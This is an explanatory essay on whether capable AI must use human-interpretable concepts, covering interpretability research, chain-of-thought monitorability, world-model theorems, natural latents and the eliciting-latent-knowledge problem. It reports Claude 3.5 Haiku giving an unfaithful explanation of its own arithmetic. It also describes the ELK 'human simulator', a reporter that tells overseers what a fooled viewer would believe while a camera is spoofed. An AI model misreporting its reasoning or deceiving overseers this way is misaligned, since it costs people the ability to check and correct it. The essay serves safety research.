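# Does general intelligence need concepts that humans can understand? Legibility and capability in AI

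## What it means for a machine's thinking to be legible

Legibility is how easily a person, or a weaker AI system that people already trust, can follow a piece of reasoning and spot its errors. A proof set out line by line is more legible than a bare answer. Capability is how well a system performs tasks with a stated amount of computation, measured by its accuracy, how closely it predicts text (its prediction loss) or its playing strength in a game. Researchers disagree about whether increasing legibility or capability tends to reduce the other. They also disagree about whether a system with general intelligence, able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, would have to think in concepts that people can understand.

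The question arises because nobody writes down the rules by which today's most capable systems work. These systems are neural networks, and training sets their millions or billions of parameters. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that each step of the arithmetic is simple and fully known, but it is much less clear why the steps add up to the behaviour people see.

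### From text to the next word

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It first splits the text into tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks) and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. At this point the vector encodes little more than which token it stands for.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately with units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a result. Both parts add their output to the vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for every token in its vocabulary.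 The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass.

The network computes a great many numbers along the way, called activations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model released in April 2026, has 61 layers, 7,168 numbers in each token's vector and a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, according to the specifications site ApX.

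Developers first train a model to predict the next token in large amounts of text. They usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make attempts that earn a higher reward more likely. On a mathematics problem, the reward may depend only on the final answer, in which case it doesn't directly favour working that a person could read.

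That working is the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it gives its answer. It helps because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, the next pass can use it as input. On hard enough tasks, the written steps become a necessary part of the computation. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) rely on this point in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. On easy tasks, the text may be a rationalisation with little connection to how the model got its answer. The line between easy and hard is moving, since newer models can do more in their activations alone, as Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

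### Abstractions between input and output

An intermediate abstraction is a concept or summary that a system forms from its input and uses to reach its output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin, or it could have first worked out that the state is Texas.

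To find out, the researchers built a stand-in for the model from some 30 million features, which are patterns of activation that often match a single concept. They then traced how the features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely answer. Because a trace through a stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, they tested it by suppressing the Texas features in the real model and switching on California features, which they had identified with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The model also used a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

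An abstraction is human-interpretable if a person can understand it and use it to correctly predict what the system will do. The Texas features meet this standard because anyone who knows the state capitals could have predicted the result of the swap.

People can also grasp concepts that they would never use themselves. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway in the network estimates that the sum is near 92, while another works out that it ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Hardly anyone adds this way, yet it is easy to follow. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add by manipulating the helices. Understanding this method takes some mathematics. So "human-interpretable" is a looser standard than "human-like", and how loose it is depends on how much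 study the reader may put in. Much of the disagreement over whether machines need human concepts is about which standard to apply and how much study to allow.

### Checking an answer and knowing where it came from

Legibility is about whether someone can check an answer. Explanation is about whether anyone knows how the system reached it.

Haiku's addition shows that an explanation can be easy to follow without being accurate. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it gave the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens. Every step is correct and a child could check it, but the researchers found the two pathways in the network and no carrying. The likely reason for the mismatch, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that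 people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide.

An example of the reverse is a ten-line program that tests whether a twenty-digit number is prime by trying every possible divisor up to the number's square root. The program's author knows exactly how it works, but if it prints "prime", a person with pencil and paper would have to repeat billions of divisions to check the answer. If it prints two factors instead, the person can check them with one multiplication, regardless of where they came from.

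Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it matches the computation that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues scored two other properties instead, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly. The first is legibility in a narrow sense, which is whether a person can follow the text, even if the reasoning in it is confused. The second is coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. For example, a complete argument in a language the reader does not know has full coverage but no legibility.

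They applied these scores to five models from 2025, using only hard problems that the models had solved, and every average was above 95%. The grader was itself a language model, and the test was not designed to catch a model that was trying to hide something. Within those limits, the results show that models of that generation wrote out most of what a reader needed.

### Three places to look

A model's internal representations, written reasoning and finished output can each be legible. For the Dallas question, the internal representation is the group of Texas features. The written reasoning would be a sentence such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". The finished output is the word "Austin", which anyone can check in an atlas.

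Checking finished output requires no access to the model, which makes it attractive for proofs and computer programs, but it gives little indication of what the same system will do on the next task. Written reasoning is a better guide to that and is easy to read, but it may be unfaithful or leave steps out. Internal representations are closest to the computation and take the most work to study. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic estimated that studying a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours.

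A model can also put into words only part of what it represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to find the directions in a model's activations that dispose it to say a particular word, now or later. At any moment, these directions accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. When they were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning.

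In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its internal representation of that item with the representation of another. Swapping only the part made up of word-like directions, about 6 to 7% of the representation's variance, brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other 93% or so did this in 5% of trials. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that outside researchers have replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The method detects only concepts that a single token can name, so the share of variance it finds probably understates how much of the model's activity people could name, and the rest is not necessarily beyond understanding.

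### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers often can't understand a network by noting what each neuron responds to, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In Inception v1, an older image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a network small enough to work through by hand. It has to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them:

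h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of five feature values, h is the pair of numbers in the middle, W is a table of learned weights and b is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the features are active most of the time, the network keeps the two most important and drops the other three. When they are rarely active, it can keep all five by representing them as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

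Neighbouring arrows are then 72 degrees apart. When one feature is fully active, it also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours and at about −0.81 on the two arrows further round. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative offset removes the 0.31s. The scheme fails when several features are active together, but this seldom happens if each is rare. However, each of the two middle numbers, which act as neurons, responds to nearly all of the features, so looking at either one alone reveals little about which features are active.

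How many features a layer can hold depends on how the rest of the network recovers them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the theoretical result that if a single linear map must recover every combination of active features, the layer's width has to grow nearly with the square of the number active at once. More complex methods that exploit sparsity can work with a width proportional to that number.

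Researchers have not settled whether superposition makes neurons polysemantic in large language models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this a hypothesis and notes that polysemantic neurons could have other causes. Some neurons may also be more useful for understanding a model than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating mixed concepts.

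A neural network can be organised at a larger scale even when its single neurons look jumbled. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small networks on eleven cognitive tasks and looked for parts they could switch off to damage performance on one task while sparing another. In one type of network, choosing neurons by how specialised they looked gave a separation score of zero. Looking for combinations of neurons instead raised the score to 0.47, not far below the 0.59 that single neurons gave in a network with visibly specialised units. An unreadable neuron is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks concepts people could understand.

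### Necessity, convergence and cost

People arguing about legible AI often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The necessity claim is that general intelligence requires human-interpretable abstractions. The convergence claim is that capable systems tend to develop such abstractions even when nobody requires them to. The tradeoff claim is that imposing these abstractions lowers capability. The legibility tax is the amount of capability lost compared with a system trained only for performance.

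Any one of these three claims could be true while the other two are false. Suppose networks trained only for performance never form human-interpretable concepts, and they excel at narrow tasks but don't reach general intelligence until their designers build such concepts in. Then necessity is true and convergence is false, and imposing the concepts raises capability. Now suppose nearly every capable system develops concepts people can understand, perhaps because people wrote its training data, but a few reach general intelligence another way. Then convergence is true and necessity is false, and requiring most systems to use the concepts they already have need not reduce their capability. Finally, suppose the best systems use abstractions nobody can follow and perform worse when forced to use ours. Then the only true claim is that imposing human concepts reduces capability.

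A model may represent a human concept such as Texas internally and still lose speed or accuracy when it has to spell out every step for a reader.

The Dallas experiment supports convergence, though only in one model and in an example the researchers chose because their method worked on it. It doesn't bear on necessity, because a system that uses a concept might have managed without it. The dependence of complex reasoning on word-like directions is closer to evidence of necessity, but it concerns how one family of models, trained largely on human writing, is organised. A single generally intelligent system without human-interpretable abstractions would refute the necessity claim. Such a system would be hard to recognise, because failing to find these abstractions may only reflect the limits of the tools. Testing whether legibility reduces capability requires two systems that differ only in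 the demand for legibility. Otherwise, the legible one may be weaker because its makers had less data or computing power.

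## The argument that a superintelligent system need not use human concepts

The usual argument against the claim that general intelligence needs human-understandable concepts is an argument in principle, so it does not require an example of a generally intelligent system that lacks such concepts. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at practically every intellectual task.

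Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this argument bluntly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". His example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Its numbers are opaque, and he thinks what they encode is very likely too alien to translate into comprehensible human thinking, even if better tools let people read the numbers.

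The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more cautious. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) lists the opacity of an AI's thinking among the obstacles to understanding and controlling what it is trying to do. Superhuman systems may use concepts and patterns of thought that people cannot understand, and it may be impossible to reach full superintelligence while forcing a system to think mainly in human-legible ways. Carlsmith adds in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a strange motive isn't necessarily dangerous, but its strangeness makes it harder to predict how it will apply in a new case.

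With some links filled in that both writers leave implicit, the argument goes like this:

1. Training selects for performance. It favours whatever internal concepts produce good results, whether or not a person could follow them.
2. Human concepts suit human senses, memories and needs, and other concepts can support equally good predictions and plans.
3. A system that outperforms people across the board does so partly by using patterns that people have missed.
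4. People could not grasp some of those patterns, even with good tools and a lot of study.
5. So a superintelligent system need not think in human-interpretable concepts, and forcing it to do so would make it less capable.

A single possible superintelligent system that works without human concepts is enough to show that such a system need not use them. Yudkowsky's "very likely" is a much stronger claim, because it requires human concepts to be rare among those that work well. The main reply, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the structure of the world leads different minds to the same concepts. The last clause of the conclusion is a version of the tradeoff claim and depends heavily on the fourth step.

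Yudkowsky illustrates that step with an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century could study a correct design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physical laws that nobody then knew. But this person could have learned the physics from a teacher, so the example doesn't show that some designs are beyond human capacity to understand, which the fourth step requires.

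*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, describes such a gap through the imagined memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one memoir, the humans may study the world freely but may take only actions that the ants could recognise. When a fungus strikes, they can steer infected ants away from the colony, but they may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. The restriction imposes a large legibility tax on the ants, and no amount of teaching the ants would reduce it.

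Conitzer assumes a gap this wide without arguing that one will exist. Ants also lack the language, writing and mathematics that people have used to acquire concepts their ancestors did not have. Given enough time, people could perhaps learn any concept a machine might use, but that would not help someone who has to approve a plan this week if the concept takes ten years to learn.

### What a capable agent has to learn

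The second step gives a system some, but not complete, freedom in its choice of concepts. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could emerge without explicit internal representations of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

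*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that *world model* has several meanings. Here it means an estimate of the probability that each action will lead from one state of the environment to another. The theorem covers environments that have a finite number of states and in which these probabilities stay fixed. The agent must be able to observe every state and reach it from any other. The agent is a policy, a rule that maps a goal and the history so far to an action.

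A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to that depth: its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. From the policy alone, one can then work out each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

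For an action that works half the time, the estimate of its success probability is off by at most 0.1 if the agent is as good as possible on goals of depth 51. Reducing the maximum error to 0.01 requires a depth of 5,001. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, it must handle a depth of 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. An agent that is competent at long-horizon goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

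Rare events are an exception. When an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error allowed at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent need not have learned that the outcome is possible.

The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. An experimenter has the agent press the button 100 times and lets it choose between the goal of having the door open at most 30 times and the goal of having it open more than 30 times. The agent must commit to one goal with its first move. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so its choice shows roughly whether the probability is above or below 30%. Repeating the test with other thresholds narrows the estimate.

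Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered deeper goals. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal at such goals but whose policy contains no information about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to less general agents.

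This is a real constraint on alien minds. No agent can be good at many long tasks while lacking information about how its world behaves. In a world with too many states to list, an agent of limited size can hold that information only in some condensed form, so it needs abstractions of some kind. (The theorem does not include this last inference, but it is hard to see how an agent could avoid it.)

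The theorem by Richens and colleagues does not limit which abstractions an agent uses. Its procedure for recovering a world model uses only the agent's behaviour, so it gives the same result for any two agents that behave alike, even if they work differently inside. Two weather forecasters could issue identical forecasts while one thinks about warm fronts and the other computes a thousand unnamed weighted sums of pressure readings. The experimenter also supplies the list of states, so the recovered model is expressed in the experimenter's vocabulary. Richens and colleagues say that they recover the true dynamics of the environment rather than the model the agent itself uses, if it uses one.

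They suggest that overseers could extract predictions from opaque agents in this way. This would be useful even if the agents' concepts were alien, because the predictions would be about states that people had defined. However, people would have to define those states well enough to specify the goals, and an environment with 20 states is far simpler than a city or an economy.

### Skill that people cannot spell out

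Humans are generally intelligent, but they cannot put much of their skill into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, illustrates this because it had separate parts for searching through possible continuations and for judging positions. The search is easy to follow, since it consists of board positions reached by one move after another. The judgement came from a neural network, which condensed the experience of a huge number of games into an estimate of how promising a position was. No short argument could reproduce that estimate. A professional player's feeling that a move is right also comes from the experience of many games.

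A professional Go player who had to choose the move they could best justify aloud would probably play worse. AlphaGo would probably have played worse too if its designers had moved most of its computing time from the network to the search. The designers could instead have made it display a few lines of play chosen to agree with the network's evaluation. Viewers might have found these lines convincing, but they would have learned little about how the network reached its evaluation, and refuting a line would not have changed that evaluation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added numbers by carrying the 1 had the same weakness.

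The example rules out one strong form of the necessity claim, that general intelligence requires reasoning that is legible at every step, because human reasoning does not meet that standard. It is weaker evidence about concepts, since people can share a concept that none of them can define. A professional who cannot justify a move may still see the board in terms that other professionals share, and a talented student can acquire the same feeling by playing thousands of games. The example makes a legibility tax plausible, but as a thought experiment it does not show how large the tax would be.

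Yudkowsky argues that because words expose only the surface of human thought, it is hard and probably impossible to train a powerful system entirely by imitating them, unless the system becomes able to figure out the people who produced the words. Today's strongest models are not a clean test of this claim, because their developers also train them with reinforcement learning.

### Cheng's argument from expert systems

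Cheng (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion about unspoken skill in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, arguing that the valuable abilities of large language models (LLMs) are exactly those that human-readable rules cannot capture. The argument is a proof by contradiction. If people could fully explain an LLM, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. These rules would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that dominated AI in the 1980s, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs, so the rules cannot cover everything the LLM does, which contradicts the assumption that it can be fully explained.

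The argument is weakest where it generalizes from expert systems to all rules. Expert systems contained only the rules that people managed to write down, but the argument depends on a claim about every set of rules that could exist. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah remarks that people cannot write a program to classify images, but can train a neural network that creates one. The engineers of the 1980s got their rules by asking specialists, who could not say all that they knew. That is enough to explain why their programs were weak, without assuming that every possible set of rules would be weak.

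"Human-readable" is also ambiguous. A trained LLM running on a digital computer follows a finite set of rules, each of the form "multiply these inputs by these weights, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero". Anyone who knows school arithmetic can read each rule, and the whole set has all the LLM's abilities because it is the LLM. If a set counts as readable when each of its rules is readable, then some readable sets are as capable as LLMs and the proof has a false premise. If a set counts as readable only when a person can understand it as a whole, the LLM's rules no longer qualify, but Cheng then needs evidence that every set a person could understand this way would be weak. The expert systems people happened to build don't provide that evidence.

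Cheng's second argument does not depend on this history. It starts with Cook Ding, a butcher of legendary skill in the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, and the best value of each of these depends on the others. Cheng holds that discrete rules cannot, even in principle, capture variables that are continuously coupled in this way.

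Yet physicists routinely describe systems whose parts all affect one another. The pull on each planet depends on the positions of all the others, and a few equations state how. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools that only approximate a continuous reality. Even if that is true of Ding's butchery, it does not apply to language models, which run on digital hardware using numbers of limited precision. An LLM therefore has a complete discrete description, so the difficulty of explaining it must have another cause. Cheng also grants that a thick enough manual could in theory describe Ding's skill, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could write it down even in principle.

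Cheng argues that an LLM could not explain itself either, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself. But Gödel's theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove. It does not stop a program from containing a full description of itself, and writing a program that prints its own source code is a standard exercise for students.

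Cheng's case still leaves a serious problem of size and interconnection. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger summarized Olah's opinions in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, warning that the post was his own interpretation. Olah thought that researchers could turn a neural network back into code that people can understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network.

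Nobody keeps the whole Linux kernel in mind. Programmers can work on it because it is divided into parts with known purposes, so they can predict what one part will do while ignoring most of the rest. A list of a network's weights doesn't mark any such divisions. Even if people can read each rule individually, they can understand the rules together only if someone can find reliable summaries of large groups of them. Those summaries would be human-interpretable abstractions above the level of the rules, and whether such abstractions exist is the question the proof was supposed to settle.

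Cheng also cites a more modest 2025 theorem, which shows that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. The theorem does not establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or how much the errors matter. An explanation would still be good enough for most purposes if it failed only on meaningless strings of characters, but not if it failed on dangerous requests, even rare ones.

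### Olah's curve

Some networks may be easier to summarize well than others. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a curve Olah liked to draw, in which interpretability falls, rises and then falls again as models become stronger.

The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to read because each input has a single coefficient. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to read. According to Olah, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models grow stronger still, their concepts become crisper and the models become easier to read, up to about human level. Beyond that, Olah conjectured, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

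The post gave little evidence for the curve. Its only comparison between neural networks is that Inception v1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier, which is relevant only to the rising part. The idea of confused substitutes fits well with superposition, which also results from a lack of capacity. The final fall was a guess about systems that did not yet exist.

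Others have doubted that the fall in interpretability must come soon, or at all. Hubinger suggested that the prediction may depend on assuming that humans interpret the system unaided. For an "amplified" overseer, who has help from AI, interpretability might level off or keep rising. In *AN #80*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah guessed that systems ten times more intelligent than people would probably still use concepts people can understand, and that better, alien ones would come later. This guess is hard to test because there is no agreed scale for measuring "ten times more intelligent".

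If the curve is roughly right, the convergence claim holds for models up to about human level and the necessity claim fails somewhere above it. A person could then accept the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as real and still agree with Yudkowsky about superintelligence. Success in interpreting today's models would be a poor guide to models beyond the peak. A system can be far above people in one field and below them in another, so researchers can look for alien concepts in narrow systems that are already superhuman, such as the chess program AlphaZero.

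### The diamond in the vault

A system's non-human concepts would matter less if it could translate them and answer questions in human terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show why it is difficult to train a system to do this.

In one thought experiment, a vault contains a diamond, a camera and machinery for keeping thieves out. One AI model, the predictor, takes in the video so far and a proposed plan for the machinery, and predicts the video that will follow. A planning program searches for plans whose predicted video still shows the diamond. Some plans achieve this by interfering with the camera. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, which builds on the thought experiment, gives the example of a screen placed in front of the camera that displays a picture of the diamond. To predict the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the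 screen, and even the theft behind it, but a person watching the predicted video sees only a diamond.

The researchers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into an answer. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

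When the camera is working, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. When the diamond is gone and the screen is up, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Adding such cases to the training data can't separate the two, because people fooled by the screen would also label the cases "yes", which would reward the human simulator and penalise the direct translator.

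The direct translator's answers vary between situations that look the same on camera, so one proposed remedy is for trainers to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could pick at random among the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video, using the predictor's internal state only as a source of random numbers. Its answers would vary, but they would not reflect what the predictor represents.

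In the simplest case, the predictor has a concept of a diamond, and the only difficulty is getting an honest report. Alien concepts add a second difficulty. A very simple predictor might treat the diamond as one of its basic objects, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* observes, but a more complex one might not. If the predictor tracks only atoms, a direct translator must specify which arrangements of atoms amount to a diamond on a pedestal. A human simulator needs only a model of a person watching a video, which is no harder to build when the predictor's concepts are strange. If training favours simpler solutions, stranger concepts therefore make it more likely to produce the human simulator.

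The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that would work even in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal as soon as someone describes a plausible way for it to fail. Its counterexamples do not show that training would usually produce a human simulator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) collects some relevant evidence from real models. These models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found linear directions in their activations that track whether a statement is true, without using labels for truth. This is encouraging because reading off a linear direction is about the simplest translation there could be. But the models were trained largely on human writing, and people could check the statements for themselves.

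Some questions may have no faithful translation. Conitzer gives the example of people who care about what happens to ghosts. A system that has worked out that ghosts don't exist cannot tell these people how the ghosts are doing, even if it is honest and fully understands the question.

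## Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

The main reply to the argument for alien concepts is that some abstractions fit the world better than others, so capable minds that study the same world will tend to find the same ones. Rohin Shah, for instance, expects AI systems to become easier to interpret as they improve, because he thinks they will start using the concepts people use.

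In an online discussion of this prediction, a critic objected that it places abstractions along a line, so that every improving system must pass through human concepts. The critic instead pictured a space with many dimensions, since describing an abstraction takes many bits of information. On its way past human level, a system must at some stage have concepts that predict about as well as human ones. But it can take many routes, and two sets of concepts can predict equally well and have little else in common.

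Others replied that the world largely determines which concepts are useful. Trees, for example, are a recurring pattern on Earth that even aliens would notice if they paid attention. Betrayal is a harder case because it depends on how human minds work, and most human values involve concepts of this kind. One participant guessed that any system that has to deal with people would need the concept of betrayal.

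The critic also pointed out that people would not know about patterns they were unable to conceive of, even patterns as useful as trees. For most of human history, nobody had the concept of entropy, although it would have helped with prediction. And a system could be hard to understand even if only a minority of its concepts were strange.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes the case for shared concepts more precise. His candidates for these concepts are natural latents. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. If the observations come in several parts, a latent is natural when it meets two conditions:

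- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given the latent. Anyone who knows the latent can learn nothing more about one part by looking at the others.
- **Redundancy:** if any one part is left out, the remaining parts are enough to recover the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a standard example. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the temperature of the rest. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in a distant chunk.

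A coin makes the conditions easier to check. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.6 and someone flips it 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. To check redundancy, split the flips into two halves of 500. The share of heads in each half estimates the bias with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

Each half will typically contain 300 heads, give or take 11, and so give an estimate of the bias between 0.58 and 0.62. The bias is therefore a natural latent of the two halves, but only approximately, because neither half contains enough flips to distinguish a bias of 0.600 from one of 0.605. The exact order of heads and tails in the first half is not a natural latent, because nobody could recover it from the second half.

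The way the observations are divided matters. If every flip is a separate part, leaving one out loses little information, since the other 999 still give the bias with a standard error of 0.0155. But one flip reveals very little about the bias, so this division fails a stricter form of redundancy, which requires each part alone to be enough. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the stricter form and suggest grouping many observations into a few large chunks. With only two parts, the two forms are the same.

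### Translating between two minds

Wentworth and David Lorell asked when one agent can be certain that its concepts translate into another's. Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. It assumes that they divide some of their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to them. It also assumes that each agent's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent. The latents can otherwise differ in any way.

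Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

A natural latent is sufficient because X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so they share all the information in it. Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must contain that information too. A natural latent is also necessary. Bob could use a complete record of X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, and he could equally use X₂. If every latent Bob might use determines Alice's, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition.

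In the coin example, Alice might remember only the bias while Bob remembers the sequence of the first 500 flips. Their memories look nothing alike, but anyone with Bob's record can estimate the bias to within a few hundredths.

The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂ bits, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common. The batches usually agree, so the redundancy error is only about 0.058 bits. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss.

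This partly answers the critic. If a human concept is natural, an AI that makes the same predictions and fully explains how the parts are related must hold enough information to determine that concept, however it arrived at its own abstractions.

However, the theorem assumes equal predictions, so it offers no guarantee for patterns that an AI has found and people have missed, which are the cases that matter most for superintelligence. Because Alice and Bob may disagree about other observations, the theorem can still apply to everyday matters on which people and an AI make the same forecasts.

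The theorem also constrains only what information a latent contains, not how hard that information is to extract. Bob could store the coin's bias in encrypted form. His latent would still determine Alice's, but she could not read the bias without the key. In the thought experiment about the diamond in the vault, the theorem might guarantee that the predictor's activations determine whether the diamond is there, but researchers would still have to train a reporter to translate them honestly.

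Not every set of observations has an interesting natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from each part of the observations, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are coins, dice, gases and systems with both fast and slow changes, which are very different from concepts such as betrayal.

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that real minds converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between the parts, so it should suit a system that can pass on only a limited amount of information. It is also the largest summary that every part contains, so it should suit a system that cannot rely on any single input. They add that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be hard to explain unless babies had already picked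 out the likely meanings. They also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as evidence that separate AI systems converge.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world. Here, the shadows are pictures and text.

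Two networks' vectors may differ in length and in what each number stands for, so researchers can't compare them directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network places close together. They used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten others with the nearest vectors in a vision model, and for its caption, the ten nearest captions in a language model. The score is the proportion of neighbours the two lists share, averaged over all the picture-caption pairs. Identical lists would score 1, and with the 1,024 pairs they used, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

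Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models, using photographs of places. Models that did well on more tasks had more similar neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models more closely. The highest score for a match between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

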